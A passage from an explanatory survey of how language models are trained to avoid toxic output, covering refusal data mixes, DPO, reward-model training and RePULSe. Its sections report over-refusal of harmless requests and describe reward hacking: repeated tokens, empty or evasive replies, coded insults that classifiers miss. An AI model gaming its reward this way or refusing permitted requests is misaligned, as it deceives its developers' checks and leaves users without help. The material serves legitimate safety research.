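People can write the replies, but recent projects often generate them with a language model. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) prepared two versions of its fine-tuning data, one with replies from the model being trained and one with replies from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers generate safe replies using hidden instructions to refuse clearly, redirect the user to something legitimate, and never mention that the text is training data. They then remove these instructions, so the trained model has to behave this way without them.

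Safe replies tend to sound alike. According to *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026), refusals have to be "direct, unambiguous, and legally defensible", which leaves few acceptable wordings. The paper uses more than 100,000 refusals extracted from the training mixture of Tulu 3, an open family of chat models. The mixture has over 939,000 examples, so refusals make up roughly a tenth of it. A model trained on so many similar replies can reduce its loss by learning a stock opening without learning much about which requests to refuse.

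#### How developers set the mix

For this reason, developers mix the refusals with ordinary requests and helpful answers. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) tested five models trained only on refusals. Three refused more than 80% of harmless requests within 10 training steps, and the other two did so within 30.

Adding helpful examples made the models more selective about what they refused, but the best proportion differed between them. With 70% helpful examples, the model ALLaM refused 94.7% of harmful requests and 28.1% of harmless ones. With 95%, the figures were 92.4% and 17.7%. Another model, Fanar, refused only 79.0% of harmful requests with the 95% mix, below the researchers' target of 90%. The researchers did not give every mix the same amount of training, so these results do not establish the effect of the ratio alone.

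Other projects use a much larger share of safety examples. *Safety Mid-Training* uses a standard mix of 10,000 examples, half about safety and half general. The safety examples come from WildJailbreak and PKU-SafeRLHF, two public collections of risky requests, and the general ones cover instructions, conversation and school mathematics. The researchers also made one mix with no general examples and one with no safety examples, to test whether the effects of an earlier training stage would last through fine-tuning on only one kind of example.

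The best-documented attempt to find a ratio of safety examples to general ones is *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), which describes a small Brazilian-Portuguese chat model. The project reports negative results with preference training, and the model's safety came from supervised examples. An early version refused too many harmless requests. The developers fixed most of this by restoring the proportion of general examples, but the model still refused some requests about helping a friend in crisis until they repeated good answers to such requests more often in the data. They tested with only 16 safety prompts and 34 harmless ones, which was enough to find faults but too few to measure how common they were.

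The developers then varied only the proportion of general data. They kept 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers fixed and trained six versions in which general data made up 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 or 60% of the mix, so refusals fell from about 76% of the examples to 34%. Changing one thing at a time is slow for a large model, but it avoids the weakness of the Arabic comparison.

The kind of harmless request matters as well as the number. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights on the hardest attacks, then added an equal number of harmless requests phrased like attacks. Adding these requests raised the share of successful attacks from 2.1% to 5.1%, but cut refusals of plain harmless requests from about a third to about 15%. Most developers of a general assistant would probably accept that trade-off.

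Training on safe replies does not prevent all toxic language, because its effect depends on the model treating the input as a request it should refuse. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* had four chat models from the Llama and Qwen families continue statements from *ToxiGen*. The models' developers had already trained them to be safe, but between 34% and 40% of the continuations scored as toxic. The training may not have carried over because a list of prejudiced statements with no question attached looks little like a typical request in a safety dataset.

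### Preference pairs

Preference training includes the unwanted reply in the loss. Each example has a prompt x, a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻. In the original version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), people choose between two replies that the model wrote. For toxicity, researchers often create the pairs automatically, with a harmless reply as y⁺ and a toxic one as y⁻.

#### Deriving the loss

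*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the loss from an older aim in reinforcement learning: the trained model p should produce replies with a high reward while staying close to the original model p₀. The reward r(x, y) measures how good a reply y is for a prompt x. The derivation has five steps.

1. The aim is to maximise E[r(x, y)] − β D(p‖p₀), where E is the average over replies written by p, D is the KL divergence, and β is the cost of moving away from the original model.
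2. Define a model p\*(y|x) = p₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this into the aim gives β log Z(x) − β D(p‖p\*). The first term does not depend on p, and the divergence is smallest when p equals p\*, so p\* is the best possible model.
3. Solve the definition of p\* for the reward: r(x, y) = β log(p\*(y|x) / p₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x).
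4. Assume that people prefer y⁺ to y⁻ with probability σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). This is the Bradley–Terry model. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The subtraction removes Z(x), which nobody could compute in practice because it requires a sum over all possible replies.
5. Put the model under training in place of p\*, and take minus the logarithm of the probability that people would make the recorded choice:

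L = −log σ( β [ log(p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x)) − log(p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

The developer therefore needs only the preference pairs and a copy of the original model. They don't need a separate reward model, or to have the model generate text during training.

#### One pair with numbers

Suppose a user asks the same question twice. The original model assigns a probability of 0.010 to the reply "Sure, here it is again" and 0.020 to "Are you stupid?" Let β be 0.1.

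Before training, p and p₀ are the same, so both ratios are 1 and their logarithms are 0. The loss is −log σ(0), or 0.693. The insult is twice as likely as the polite reply, but this doesn't affect the loss, which depends only on changes from the original model.

Suppose training raises the probability of the polite reply to 0.015 and lowers that of the insult to 0.002. The ratios are now 1.5 and 0.1, and their logarithms are 0.405 and −2.303. The difference between the logarithms is 2.708, and multiplying it by β gives 0.271. The value of σ(0.271) is 0.567, and the loss, which is minus the logarithm of that value, is also 0.567. The loss has fallen by less than a fifth, although the insult is now a tenth as likely as before.

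The strength of the next training step on this pair is proportional to σ(−0.271), or 0.43, compared with 0.5 at the start, so training still pushes the replies apart almost as hard as before. With β = 1, the same change in probabilities would have lowered the loss to 0.065 and the strength of the push to 0.06. A higher β therefore keeps the model closer to the original. The direct penalty in IF-GUIDE does not weaken in this way. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the σ weighting from their method, the model could degenerate.

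However, the loss never reaches zero. If the harmless reply is the preferred one in every pair, pushing the two replies further apart always lowers the loss a little, so developers also need a rule for when to stop training.

The loss can be low even when the polite reply has become less likely. If its probability halved to 0.005 while the insult's fell to 0.00067, the ratios would be 0.5 and 0.033, and the loss would again be 0.567. The lost probability would go to replies outside the pair, which could be better or worse than either. Because the DPO loss depends on how the two ratios compare, a developer still has to examine what the trained model writes.

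### What DPO changes inside a model

DPO can make a model much less toxic without removing the parts that produce toxic words. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) showed this in GPT-2 medium in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They made 24,576 preference pairs, using sentences from Wikipedia as prompts. The preferred continuation was the model's most probable one. The model wrote the rejected continuation while a method called PPLM pushed its activations towards toxicity.

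Training stopped when the loss on held-out pairs no longer improved, after about 6,000 pairs. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extreme toxicity, the average Perspective score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Perplexity rose from 21.7 to 23.3.

#### Neurons that promote toxic words

The researchers then looked for the cause in the model's neurons. Each layer of GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons, and each neuron has two lists of numbers, a key vector and a value vector. The model compares its current activations with the key vector to compute how strongly the neuron responds. It then multiplies the value vector by that response and adds the result to the activations, which makes some words more likely and others less.

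Lee and colleagues trained a probe on about 560,000 comments from Jigsaw to find the neurons that promote toxicity. The probe distinguished toxic from harmless comments with 94% accuracy and gave a direction for toxicity in the activations. They then selected the 128 value vectors closest to this direction. The words these vectors made most likely were mostly insults and obscenities, and different vectors promoted different kinds. Subtracting one of these vectors from the activations in the last layer lowered the average toxicity score to 0.305.

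DPO barely changed these value vectors or any of the other weights. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its values before training, where 1 means the same direction. But the toxic neurons responded less strongly. Lee and colleagues traced this to many tiny changes in earlier layers, which together moved the activations away from the region where the toxic neurons respond.

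The individual changes pointed in the opposite direction from their combined effect because most of the neurons were inactive on these prompts. An inactive neuron in GPT-2 has a slightly negative response, and multiplying a change by a negative number reverses its direction. The changes were spread over thousands of such neurons, so they could avoid toxic output while leaving the model's other behaviour nearly intact. The ability to write toxic text remains in the weights, and someone with access to them can make the model use it again.

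#### A revision of the explanation

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested whether the weaker response of the toxic neurons was enough to explain the drop in toxicity. In four untreated models, they set the responses of 256 toxic neurons to their average values after DPO and left the other neurons unchanged. If the weaker response was enough, toxicity should have fallen about as much as it did with DPO. The table shows average Detoxify scores on the same kind of difficult prompts.

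| Model | Untreated | Toxic neurons changed | DPO | Share of DPO's effect explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 | 16.5% |

The toxic neurons accounted for only a small part of DPO's reduction in toxicity, and the smallest part in Llama and Gemma. The rest came from small changes in how neurons throughout the model responded. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of these neurons contributed less to the toxicity direction and the others contributed more, with a net reduction in toxicity.

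Yang and colleagues sort the neurons that helped reduce toxicity into four groups, based on whether a neuron's value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its response before training was positive or negative. DPO lowered the responses of neurons pointing towards toxicity and raised those of neurons pointing away. When they copied the changes in all four groups into the untreated models, toxicity scores fell to 0.139 in GPT-2 medium, 0.278 in Llama, 0.260 in Gemma and 0.138 in Mistral, close to DPO's scores or below them.

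This result is less surprising given how the four groups are defined, since any neuron that came to contribute less to toxicity falls into one of them. In GPT-2 medium, the groups contain 57,501 of the 98,304 neurons. Copying these neurons keeps every change that lowered toxicity and leaves out those that raised it, which explains how it can outperform DPO. There is strong evidence that the effect is spread across the whole model, but the groups are a way of sorting neurons, not separate mechanisms.

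Both papers find that DPO barely changes the weights and leaves the toxic value vectors in place, but they disagree about why the output becomes less toxic. Lee and colleagues attribute it to the model avoiding a few toxic neurons. Yang and colleagues find that this accounts for at most about a quarter of the reduction and that neurons opposing toxicity also matter. Andrew Lee is an author of both papers, so the second is better read as a correction of the first than as a rival group's challenge. The first explanation also did best in GPT-2 medium, the only model it was based on.

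Both papers suggest that the KL penalty behind DPO may explain why the changes are so small and widespread. The penalty also favours solutions that hide a behaviour over ones that remove it. Yang and colleagues describe the remaining abilities as "thinly masked" and expect small disturbances anywhere in the network to expose them. This is consistent with the comparison by Coalson and colleagues, in which DPO left toxic words nearly as probable in Pythia-1B as before.

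### Pairs that a model makes for itself

Collecting pairs from people is slow, and Lee and colleagues' method requires a separate probe to steer the model towards toxicity. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* proposes Self-Reflective Detoxification (SRD), in which the model finds and corrects its own toxic text.

1. The model continues 8,000 statements from *ToxiGen* and marks the words in its continuations that it considers toxic. The most frequent become its signal list, usually 50 words long. The five most frequent for Llama 3.1 8B were "lazy", "stupid", "threat", "hate" and "terrible".
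2. The model continues more statements. Whenever it writes a word on the list, a second prompt asks the same model whether the text so far is toxic.
3. If the answer is yes, the model rewrites the text politely and continues from the new version. The researchers save the toxic text and its rewrite as a pair.
4. They train the model on these pairs with DPO, using the rewrite as the preferred text.

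The word list saves time because the model judges a text only when a listed word appears. However, SRD doesn't check prejudiced sentences that contain no listed word, which is a weakness on *ToxiGen*, where most toxicity is implicit. Longer lists generally worked better, although the improvement from 50 to 100 words did not justify the extra computation.

SRD works only if the model can recognise toxic text. The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 1.1% of harmless statements and missed none of the toxic ones. The base version wrongly flagged 53% of harmless statements, so a developer would need to instruction-tune a base model first.

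#### Results and baselines

The main comparison used two existing sets of pairs. ParaDetox contains rewrites by crowd workers, and DetoxLLM contains text generated by ChatGPT. The researchers trained each chat model on each set and tested it on 4,000 other *ToxiGen* statements. The table shows the percentage of continuations with a Perspective score above 0.5.

| Chat model | Untreated | ParaDetox | DetoxLLM | SRD |
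|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5 | 27.8 | 25.3 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.3 | 30.1 | 28.0 | 21.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.7 | 16.3 | 17.2 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37.1 | 33.6 | 30.7 | 13.7 |

SRD was best for every model, and Perspective played no part in making its pairs, so SRD was not trained on its grader's judgments. The comparison still favours SRD in two ways. Its training prompts came from the same dataset as the test, unlike those of its rivals. For three of the four models, the researchers also set the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, ten times as high for SRD as for ParaDetox. On the fourth, Llama 3 8B, SRD had the lowest learning rate of the three methods and still won by 6.5 percentage points, which is the most convincing result in the table.

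Comparisons with other methods produced smaller differences. CMD (Context-aware Model self-Detoxification) finds toxic passages with a separate classifier and has a language model rewrite them. When CMD and SRD started from the same 6,000 prompts, Llama 3.2 3B's share of toxic continuations fell from 26.8% to 14.4% with CMD and to 11.4% with SRD. COUNT combines pairs with an unlikelihood penalty. On ParaDetox prompts, the share was 9.2% without treatment, 6.6% with COUNT and 6.4% with SRD. SRD's advantage over COUNT is negligible, but COUNT needs someone to supply the pairs.

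The researchers also compared SRD's rewrites with those from self-correction, in which the model reasons about how to answer safely before it replies. For 3,000 prompts, between 0.07% and 1.25% of the self-corrected texts were still toxic, while none of SRD's were. This comparison measured only the quality of the data, not the behavior of models trained on it.

The effects on fluency are hard to interpret. Perplexity more than doubled for Llama 3.1 8B (from 1.85 to 4.44) and Qwen (from 2.11 to 4.82), and the two rival datasets also caused large increases in these models. It fell slightly for Llama 3.2 3B. Values this low are unusual for ordinary text and may reflect how predictable the generated text was. If so, a rise could mean more varied writing. Accuracy on MMLU did not fall for any of the four models.

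After training against toxic text, Llama 3.2 3B was also better at recognising implicit hate speech, with its accuracy on a test rising from 75.7% to 84.0%. Strict data filtering, by contrast, can make a model worse at recognising toxic text. Making the pairs takes time, however. Llama 3.1 8B needed 6.5 hours to process 3,000 statements on one A100 chip, and the full experiments used 20,000 statements.

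The preferred texts may also express prejudice politely, which a toxicity score would miss. The rewriting prompt asks the model to avoid stereotypes but also to preserve the core message. One of its examples turns "These students are lazy and don't want to work" into a sentence saying that they "may benefit from additional motivation and support", which removes the insult but keeps the claim that they lack motivation. If *ToxiGen* statements about minorities are rewritten the same way, DPO could teach a model to prefer polite versions of the same prejudice.

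## Reinforcement learning with a toxicity reward

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from a fixed set of pairs, so it can act only on replies already collected. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new replies throughout training, a program gives each one a score, or reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The simplest reward is the negative of a toxicity classifier's score. Training with such rewards has greatly reduced toxicity on the standard tests. But it also makes replies more likely when they score highly by mistake, and the usual methods make little further progress once toxic replies are rare.

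### The training loop

Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) fine-tuned the smallest version of GPT-2 this way in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*. Their reward came from a classifier they had trained on Jigsaw's collection of about 1.8 million labelled comments. Each round of training has five steps.

1. The model continues a batch of prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, writing up to 20 tokens for each.
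2. The classifier scores every continuation, with a positive reward for harmless text and a negative one for toxic text.
3. The program subtracts a KL penalty, β log(p(y|x) / p₀(y|x)), where p is the current model, p₀ is the original model, and y is the continuation of prompt x. A continuation that has become ten times as likely as it was originally loses 2.3β.
4. The program also subtracts a baseline, which is the reward for what the model writes when it always picks the most probable token. The result, called the advantage, is positive if the sampled continuation scored better than the model's default one.
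5. The update raises the log-probability of continuations with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others, in proportion to the advantage.

The update in the last step uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how far one batch can move the model. In this experiment, once a token's probability had changed by 10% in the favoured direction, changing it further did not improve the training objective.

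Faal and colleagues started β at 0.1 and raised or lowered it by up to 1% at a time to keep the KL divergence from the original model near 18. This is a loose limit. Over 20 tokens it allows an average of 0.9 per token, so a typical token in the model's output can be about 2.5 times as likely as it was before training.

The evaluation used 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic prompts, with 20 continuations of each. Expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.64 to 0.17 on the toxic prompts and from 0.36 to 0.12 on the non-toxic prompts. Toxicity probability fell from 70% to 4% on the toxic prompts and from 23% to 0.5% on the non-toxic prompts. Continued training on clean text lowered expected maximum toxicity only to 0.49 and 0.29, respectively. The toxicity scores came from Perspective, which was not used in the reward, although Perspective and the reward classifier were both trained on Jigsaw's labels.

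### The best possible model under a KL penalty

Averaged over the model's own replies, the KL penalty equals β times the KL divergence from the original model. The training therefore has the same aim as DPO, which is to maximise E[r(x, y)] − β D(p‖p₀), and the same best possible model:

p\*(y|x) = p₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The new probability of each reply is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β), and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1.

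Suppose a model has only three possible replies to a prompt, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. A classifier gives them toxicity scores of 0.02, 0.30 and 0.95, and the reward is minus the score. With β = 0.25, the three factors are exp(−0.08) = 0.923, exp(−1.2) = 0.301 and exp(−3.8) = 0.022. Multiplying them by the old probabilities gives 0.831, 0.024 and 0.00045, which add up to 0.855. Dividing each product by this sum gives the new probabilities, shown here with those for two other values of β.

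| Reply | Toxicity | Before training | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.929 | 0.971 | 0.9997 |
| Curt | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.062 | 0.028 | 0.0003 |
| Insulting | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.0005 | 2 in 10 billion |

With β = 0.25, average toxicity falls from 0.061 to 0.028, and the insult becomes about 38 times less likely. But the insult's probability never reaches zero, whereas a filter that removed every reply above a toxicity cut-off would reduce it to zero. In a million of these replies, the insult would still appear about 520 times.

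The formula also limits how far training can distort the model. Two replies with the same reward keep the same ratio of probabilities. Because no reward here can be higher than 0, no reply can become more than 1/0.855 ≈ 1.17 times as likely as before. With β = 0.05, the limit rises to 1.66. These properties hold for the ideal result, and a real training run may stop well short of it.

### Designing the reward

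#### Scoring whole texts or single sentences

When a classifier scores only the finished text, the reward arrives at the last token and doesn't show which words caused it. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) compared this design with one that gives a reward after every sentence. Both designs used Perspective to score toxicity. The whole-text reward was 1 minus the toxicity of the finished text. The reward for each sentence was the toxicity of the text before it minus the toxicity of the text up to and including it.

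For example, suppose a text's toxicity score is 0.05 after one sentence, 0.60 after two and 0.45 after three. Counting the empty text as 0, the sent, rewards are −0.05, −0.55 and +0.15, so the second sentence gets the largest penalty. These rewards add up to −0.45, while the whole-text reward would be 0.55. The two totals always differ by 1, so both designs rank finished texts in the same order, and the sentence rewards only add information about where the toxicity came from. Under both designs, adding a harmless sentence after an insult can improve the total.

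Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large with PPO on texts of up to 48 tokens and averaged the results of three runs.

| Reward | Highest toxicity among 4 continuations, averaged over prompts | Perplexity of the output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| Whole text | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| Each sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

The sentence reward lowered toxicity nearly twice as much and hardly affected fluency. Toxicity also fell faster during training, although this required more classifier calls. The toxicity figures use 4 continuations instead of 25, so they are not comparable with the EMTs elsewhere. Perplexity here measures how well a larger model, GPT-2 XL, predicts the trained model's text, which differs from the usual measure.

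#### Turning scores into labels

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) avoids PPO by turning rewards into labels, much as conditional training does during pretraining. It repeats three steps.

1. The model continues the training prompts, Perspective scores the continuations, and they all go into a growing pool.
2. The program sorts the pool by toxicity and divides it into five equal groups, each with its own label token.
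3. The model trains on texts from every group with the standard loss and a KL penalty, reading the right label before each text.

In the next round, Quark has the model write with the label of the least toxic group, so the pool gradually becomes less toxic. The reward-weighted pretraining losses only change the weight given to existing text, whereas Quark keeps producing new text that is close to the least toxic the model can currently write. Because the labels are relative, text must be less and less toxic to enter the least toxic group as training goes on. Like conditional training, Quark probably teaches the model to write toxic text after the worst label.

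Quark's KL penalty measures the divergence in the opposite direction, D(p₀‖p), so the formula for the best possible model does not apply exactly. In this direction, the penalty is greatest when the model gives almost no probability to text that the original model was likely to generate.

*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) introduced ALT, which replaces Quark's label tokens with words, from "very toxic" to "nontoxic". The model has already learned something about what these words mean, whereas it has to learn the meaning of a new token from scratch. The table compares ALT with the other methods on GPT-2 large, using 10,000 prompts and 25 continuations per prompt.

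| Method | EMT | TP | Perplexity of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.527 | 0.520 | 11.31 |
| Continued training on clean text | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 0.044 | 14.27 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.47 |
| Quark, rescored in 2023 | 0.148 | 0.018 | 12.47 |
| ALT, scored in 2023 | 0.082 | 0.004 | 12.31 |

Abadal Lloret and colleagues say that ALT reduces toxicity by 62% compared with PPO. The ALT and PPO scores come from different versions of Perspective, because the team rescored Quark's model but not the PPO one. If the newer version had lowered PPO's score by the same proportion as Quark's, the reduction would be about 50%. Compared with the rescored Quark, ALT reduces toxicity by 45%, which is still a clear improvement from changing only the labels and a few training settings.

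The training had no measurable effect when GPT-3.5 wrote longer, free-form comments on summaries instead of choosing from fixed phrases. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 51% of the time.

The methods differed much less in human ratings than in Perspective scores. Lu and colleagues showed people pairs of continuations and asked which was less toxic. Raters chose Quark's continuation in 21% of pairs and the untreated model's in 7%. Quark tied with both PPO and continued training on clean text, at 12% each, although its EMT was 0.196 and that of continued training was 0.428. Lu and colleagues nevertheless write that raters found Quark less toxic than every other method. On story openings, Quark did beat both PPO and continued training, by 15% to 8% and 16% to 10%.

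One reason is that most continuations of non-toxic prompts are harmless under any of these methods, while EMT is based only on the most toxic of 25 continuations. Another may be that Perspective scores were both the reward and the measure of the result. The choice between the better methods may matter little to a user who sees only one reply.

#### Preference models and written rules

A reward based only on toxicity does not measure whether a reply is useful. Developers of chat models therefore often train a preference model, which learns from people's choices between replies and gives each new reply a single score for overall quality. That score combines politeness with accuracy and helpfulness, so a rude but informative reply may score higher than a polite but useless one.

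People's choices between replies can be unreliable when each reply has different faults. Wu and colleagues tested this in question answering, using separate rewards that penalized irrelevance, factual errors and missing information. Workers agreed more when they marked specific errors than when they chose between whole answers, and both tasks took about six minutes per question. Models trained on the separate rewards also did better on every type of error than models trained on the preference score. The experiment did not measure toxicity, but it suggests that a developer who wants to reduce toxicity should use a separate reward for it.

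Developers can also write the rules down and have a language model grade replies against them. OpenAI used this approach, which it calls deliberative alignment, for o1 and o3. A written policy can define what counts as hateful and what doesn't, such as quoting a slur to discuss it. The developer can revise the policy without collecting new comparisons, but the result still depends on whether the grader applies it correctly.

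#### Rewarding a safe reply instead of a refusal

In OpenAI's older training, the reward depended on whether the model refused when it should. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) argues that this makes the model focus too much on the user's apparent intent. For example, o3 refused a suspiciously worded request for help igniting pyrotechnics, but gave full details when asked for the same figures in neutral wording.

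For GPT-5, OpenAI instead rewarded the reply itself:

reward = helpfulness × safety

The safety and helpfulness scores both run from 0 to 1. A reply gets a safety score of 1 if it follows the written policy, 0 if it clearly or severely breaks it, and something in between for minor violations. It gets a high helpfulness score if it does what the user asked, or if it declines with a clear explanation and useful alternatives.

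The table uses invented scores for four replies to "Write something cruel about my classmate".

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cruel message | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| A mildly mocking message | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |
| A refusal that offers help with the quarrel | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 |

A reward for correct refusal would be the same for the last two replies, while this one is clearly higher for the more useful refusal. Because the scores are multiplied, a reply with a safety score of 0 earns a total of 0, however helpful it is. However, the mocking message earns more than the bare refusal, so a grader that is too lenient about minor violations could teach the model to be mildly rude.

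Before this stage, OpenAI fine-tunes the model on examples of three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a limited answer that leaves out the harmful details, and a refusal with alternatives. A reasoning model writes the examples with the policy in its prompt. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompt, so the trained model has to recall it.

Yuan and colleagues tested the approach on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, with four replies to each. They compared two small models that differed only in safety training, and also o3 with GPT-5. In both comparisons, the new training made replies to ambiguous requests safer and left safety about the same on openly malicious ones. The remaining mistakes were less severe, and the safe replies were more helpful. Automated graders and human reviewers agreed on this overall pattern.

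These results are only indirect evidence about toxic language. The prompts include hate speech, but more than half concern crime and other wrongdoing, and the main results group prompts by the user's intent instead of by topic. Still, the approach should suit toxic language well, because the harm of an insult is in the reply itself, so a grader can detect it without guessing what the user wants.

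The paper describes OpenAI's practice in August 2025, and newer models may use a different reward. Developers of small models may not use a reward at all. Manacá-1B-Instruct-2, from 2026, relies on supervised examples instead.

### How models game the reward

Training can raise the reward without making the model better for its users. Researchers call this reward gaming or reward hacking. The KL penalty is the usual defence, but it works much better against some forms of reward hacking than others.

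The most obvious way for a model to exploit the reward is to write broken text. Faal and colleagues trained a second model without the KL penalty. It continued one prompt by repeating "cour" and another by repeating "with the relationship" until it reached the token limit. Such text contains no insults for the classifier to penalize. The model trained with the KL penalty wrote mostly grammatical sentences on the same prompts. The KL penalty helps because the original model would almost never write "cour cour cour", so making that text much more likely incurs a large penalty.

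Empty replies are a similar risk, since an empty reply contains no toxic language. Suppose the model in the three-reply example could also give an empty reply, with an initial probability of 0.1% and a toxicity score of 0. The empty reply would then have the highest reward. Its probability would rise to only 0.12% with β = 0.25, but to 96% with β = 0.002. A developer can detect a shift toward empty replies by tracking the average length of replies and the share that are empty.

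Evasive text is harder to detect because it is fluent. Even with the KL penalty, Faal and colleagues' model tended to drift towards bland subjects. It continued "Two Asian girls are talking about" with a film studio and its key players, and "I am 99 percent sure it was someone being" with an adviser responsible for a team's budget. Five published examples are too few to establish how common this is. The equivalent in a chat model would be refusing or changing the subject whenever a request mentions something sensitive. The KL penalty offers limited protection because the original model already writes plenty of bland text, so writing somewhat more of it increases the penalty only slightly. A separate reward for helpfulness, as in GPT-5's training, addresses the problem more directly.

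Lost diversity is another warning sign. In the comparison on GPT-2 large, the share of distinct word pairs in the output fell slightly, from 0.85 to 0.80, with each of PPO, Quark and ALT. The loss can be extreme without a penalty. In an experiment described below, a model trained without one completed "This man is a" with phrases like "member member" and "contributor contributor", while a model trained with a strong penalty wrote "good man", "world leader" and "college professor". In theory, the penalty preserves the relative probabilities of equally good replies. Without it, even a tiny difference in reward can lead the model to give one reply almost every time. Researchers can check for this by sampling many replies to one prompt and counting how many are really different.

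The KL penalty is least effective against toxic wording that the classifier misses. Suppose the model in the example also had a coded insult, with a probability of 0.01 and a mistaken toxicity score of only 0.05. With β = 0.25, training would barely change its probability, to 0.0096, but would cut the open insult's from 0.02 to 0.0005. The penalty keeps the coded insult from becoming much more common, but can't make it rarer, because it only holds the model near its original probabilities and the classifier gives the insult a low toxicity score. The output would also look fluent and varied, and the classifier would score it as harmless. Finding such wording takes human readers or a classifier that makes different mistakes. Classifiers can also be biased against particular dialects, and training on their scores would pass that bias on to the model.

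### Why rare insults survive

Reinforcement learning directly lowers a reply's probability only when the model writes that reply during training. As insults become rarer, the model has fewer to learn from. In the three-reply example, the insult ends up with a probability of 0.0005, so it would appear about once in every four batches of 500 samples. At a probability of one in a million, it would appear about once in every 2,000 batches. Its probability can still fall when training makes other replies more likely or similar ones less likely, but this is less reliable.

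Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, argue that rare failures matter because a service may answer billions of requests, so even a one-in-a-million failure would happen often. DPO may also fail to generalise to bad replies that are missing from its preference pairs. The paper's method, RePULSe, trains a second model to find bad replies that the first might still write.

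#### The toy experiment

To demonstrate the problem, Zhao and colleagues trained DistilGPT2, a very small language model, on the single prompt "This man is a". The model could add at most two tokens, and a toxicity classifier supplied the reward. They counted an output as bad if it contained any token from a short list of mostly swear words. Because the outputs were so short, they could calculate the total probability of all bad outputs exactly instead of estimating it from samples.

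PPO and REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm without PPO's limits on updates, both cut this probability quickly at first but then made little further progress, however many samples they drew. RePULSe kept lowering it throughout training and ended much lower. The average reward was almost the same for every method, so a developer who tracked only that average would have seen no difference between a model that still swore occasionally and one that hardly ever did.

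#### How RePULSe works

The second model, q, starts as a copy of the main model p and learns to imitate this distribution:

σ(y) ∝ p(y) exp(−γ r(y))

The minus sign makes σ favour replies with a low reward, and γ sets how strongly. Because σ also includes p(y), it gives more weight to bad replies that the main model is still fairly likely to write. In the three-reply example, the main model gives the insult a probability of 0.0005 after training. With γ = 10, the insult's probability under σ is 0.80, so a second model that matched σ would write it four times in five.

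Each round of training then has four steps.

1. The second model writes several replies to each prompt. Because it only approximates σ, the program weights each reply by its relative probability under σ divided by its probability under q.
2. The program calculates the update that would directly lower the log-probability of these replies under the main model, giving more weight to those that σ favours.
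3. The main model writes its own replies, and the program calculates an ordinary REINFORCE update from their rewards.
4. The program adds the two updates and applies them to the main model. It also trains the second model to follow σ, which changes as the main model improves.

The full loss for the main model is

L = L(REINFORCE) + α E[log p(y)], with the average over replies from σ.

The best values of α were usually between 0.1 and 0.2. Higher values reduced average performance, and lower ones suppressed bad replies less. The second term is the same direct penalty that IF-GUIDE uses in pretraining. Zhao and colleagues preferred it to the unlikelihood loss, which only weakly penalizes the improbable tokens that RePULSe targets.

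The second model, q, has to learn many kinds of bad reply, not just the easiest one to find, so its training minimises the divergence D(σ‖q), which is large when q gives low probability to replies that are likely under σ. Zhao and colleagues also tried sampling from the main model and reweighting those replies towards σ. This brings back the original problem that a batch may contain no bad replies, in which case reweighting can't help. Punishing the worst replies more heavily in the reward has the same limitation.

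RePULSe generates two sets of replies for each update, which roughly doubles the computation. To keep the comparison fair, Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same total number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the main model as the other methods did.

#### Results on larger models

The main experiments used two chat models, each with a general preference model as the reward.

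| | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Longest reply | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| KL weight β | 0.2 | 2 |
| Reward that counts as bad | Below −5 | Below −7 |
| Held-out test prompts | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Replies per prompt | 5 | 4 |
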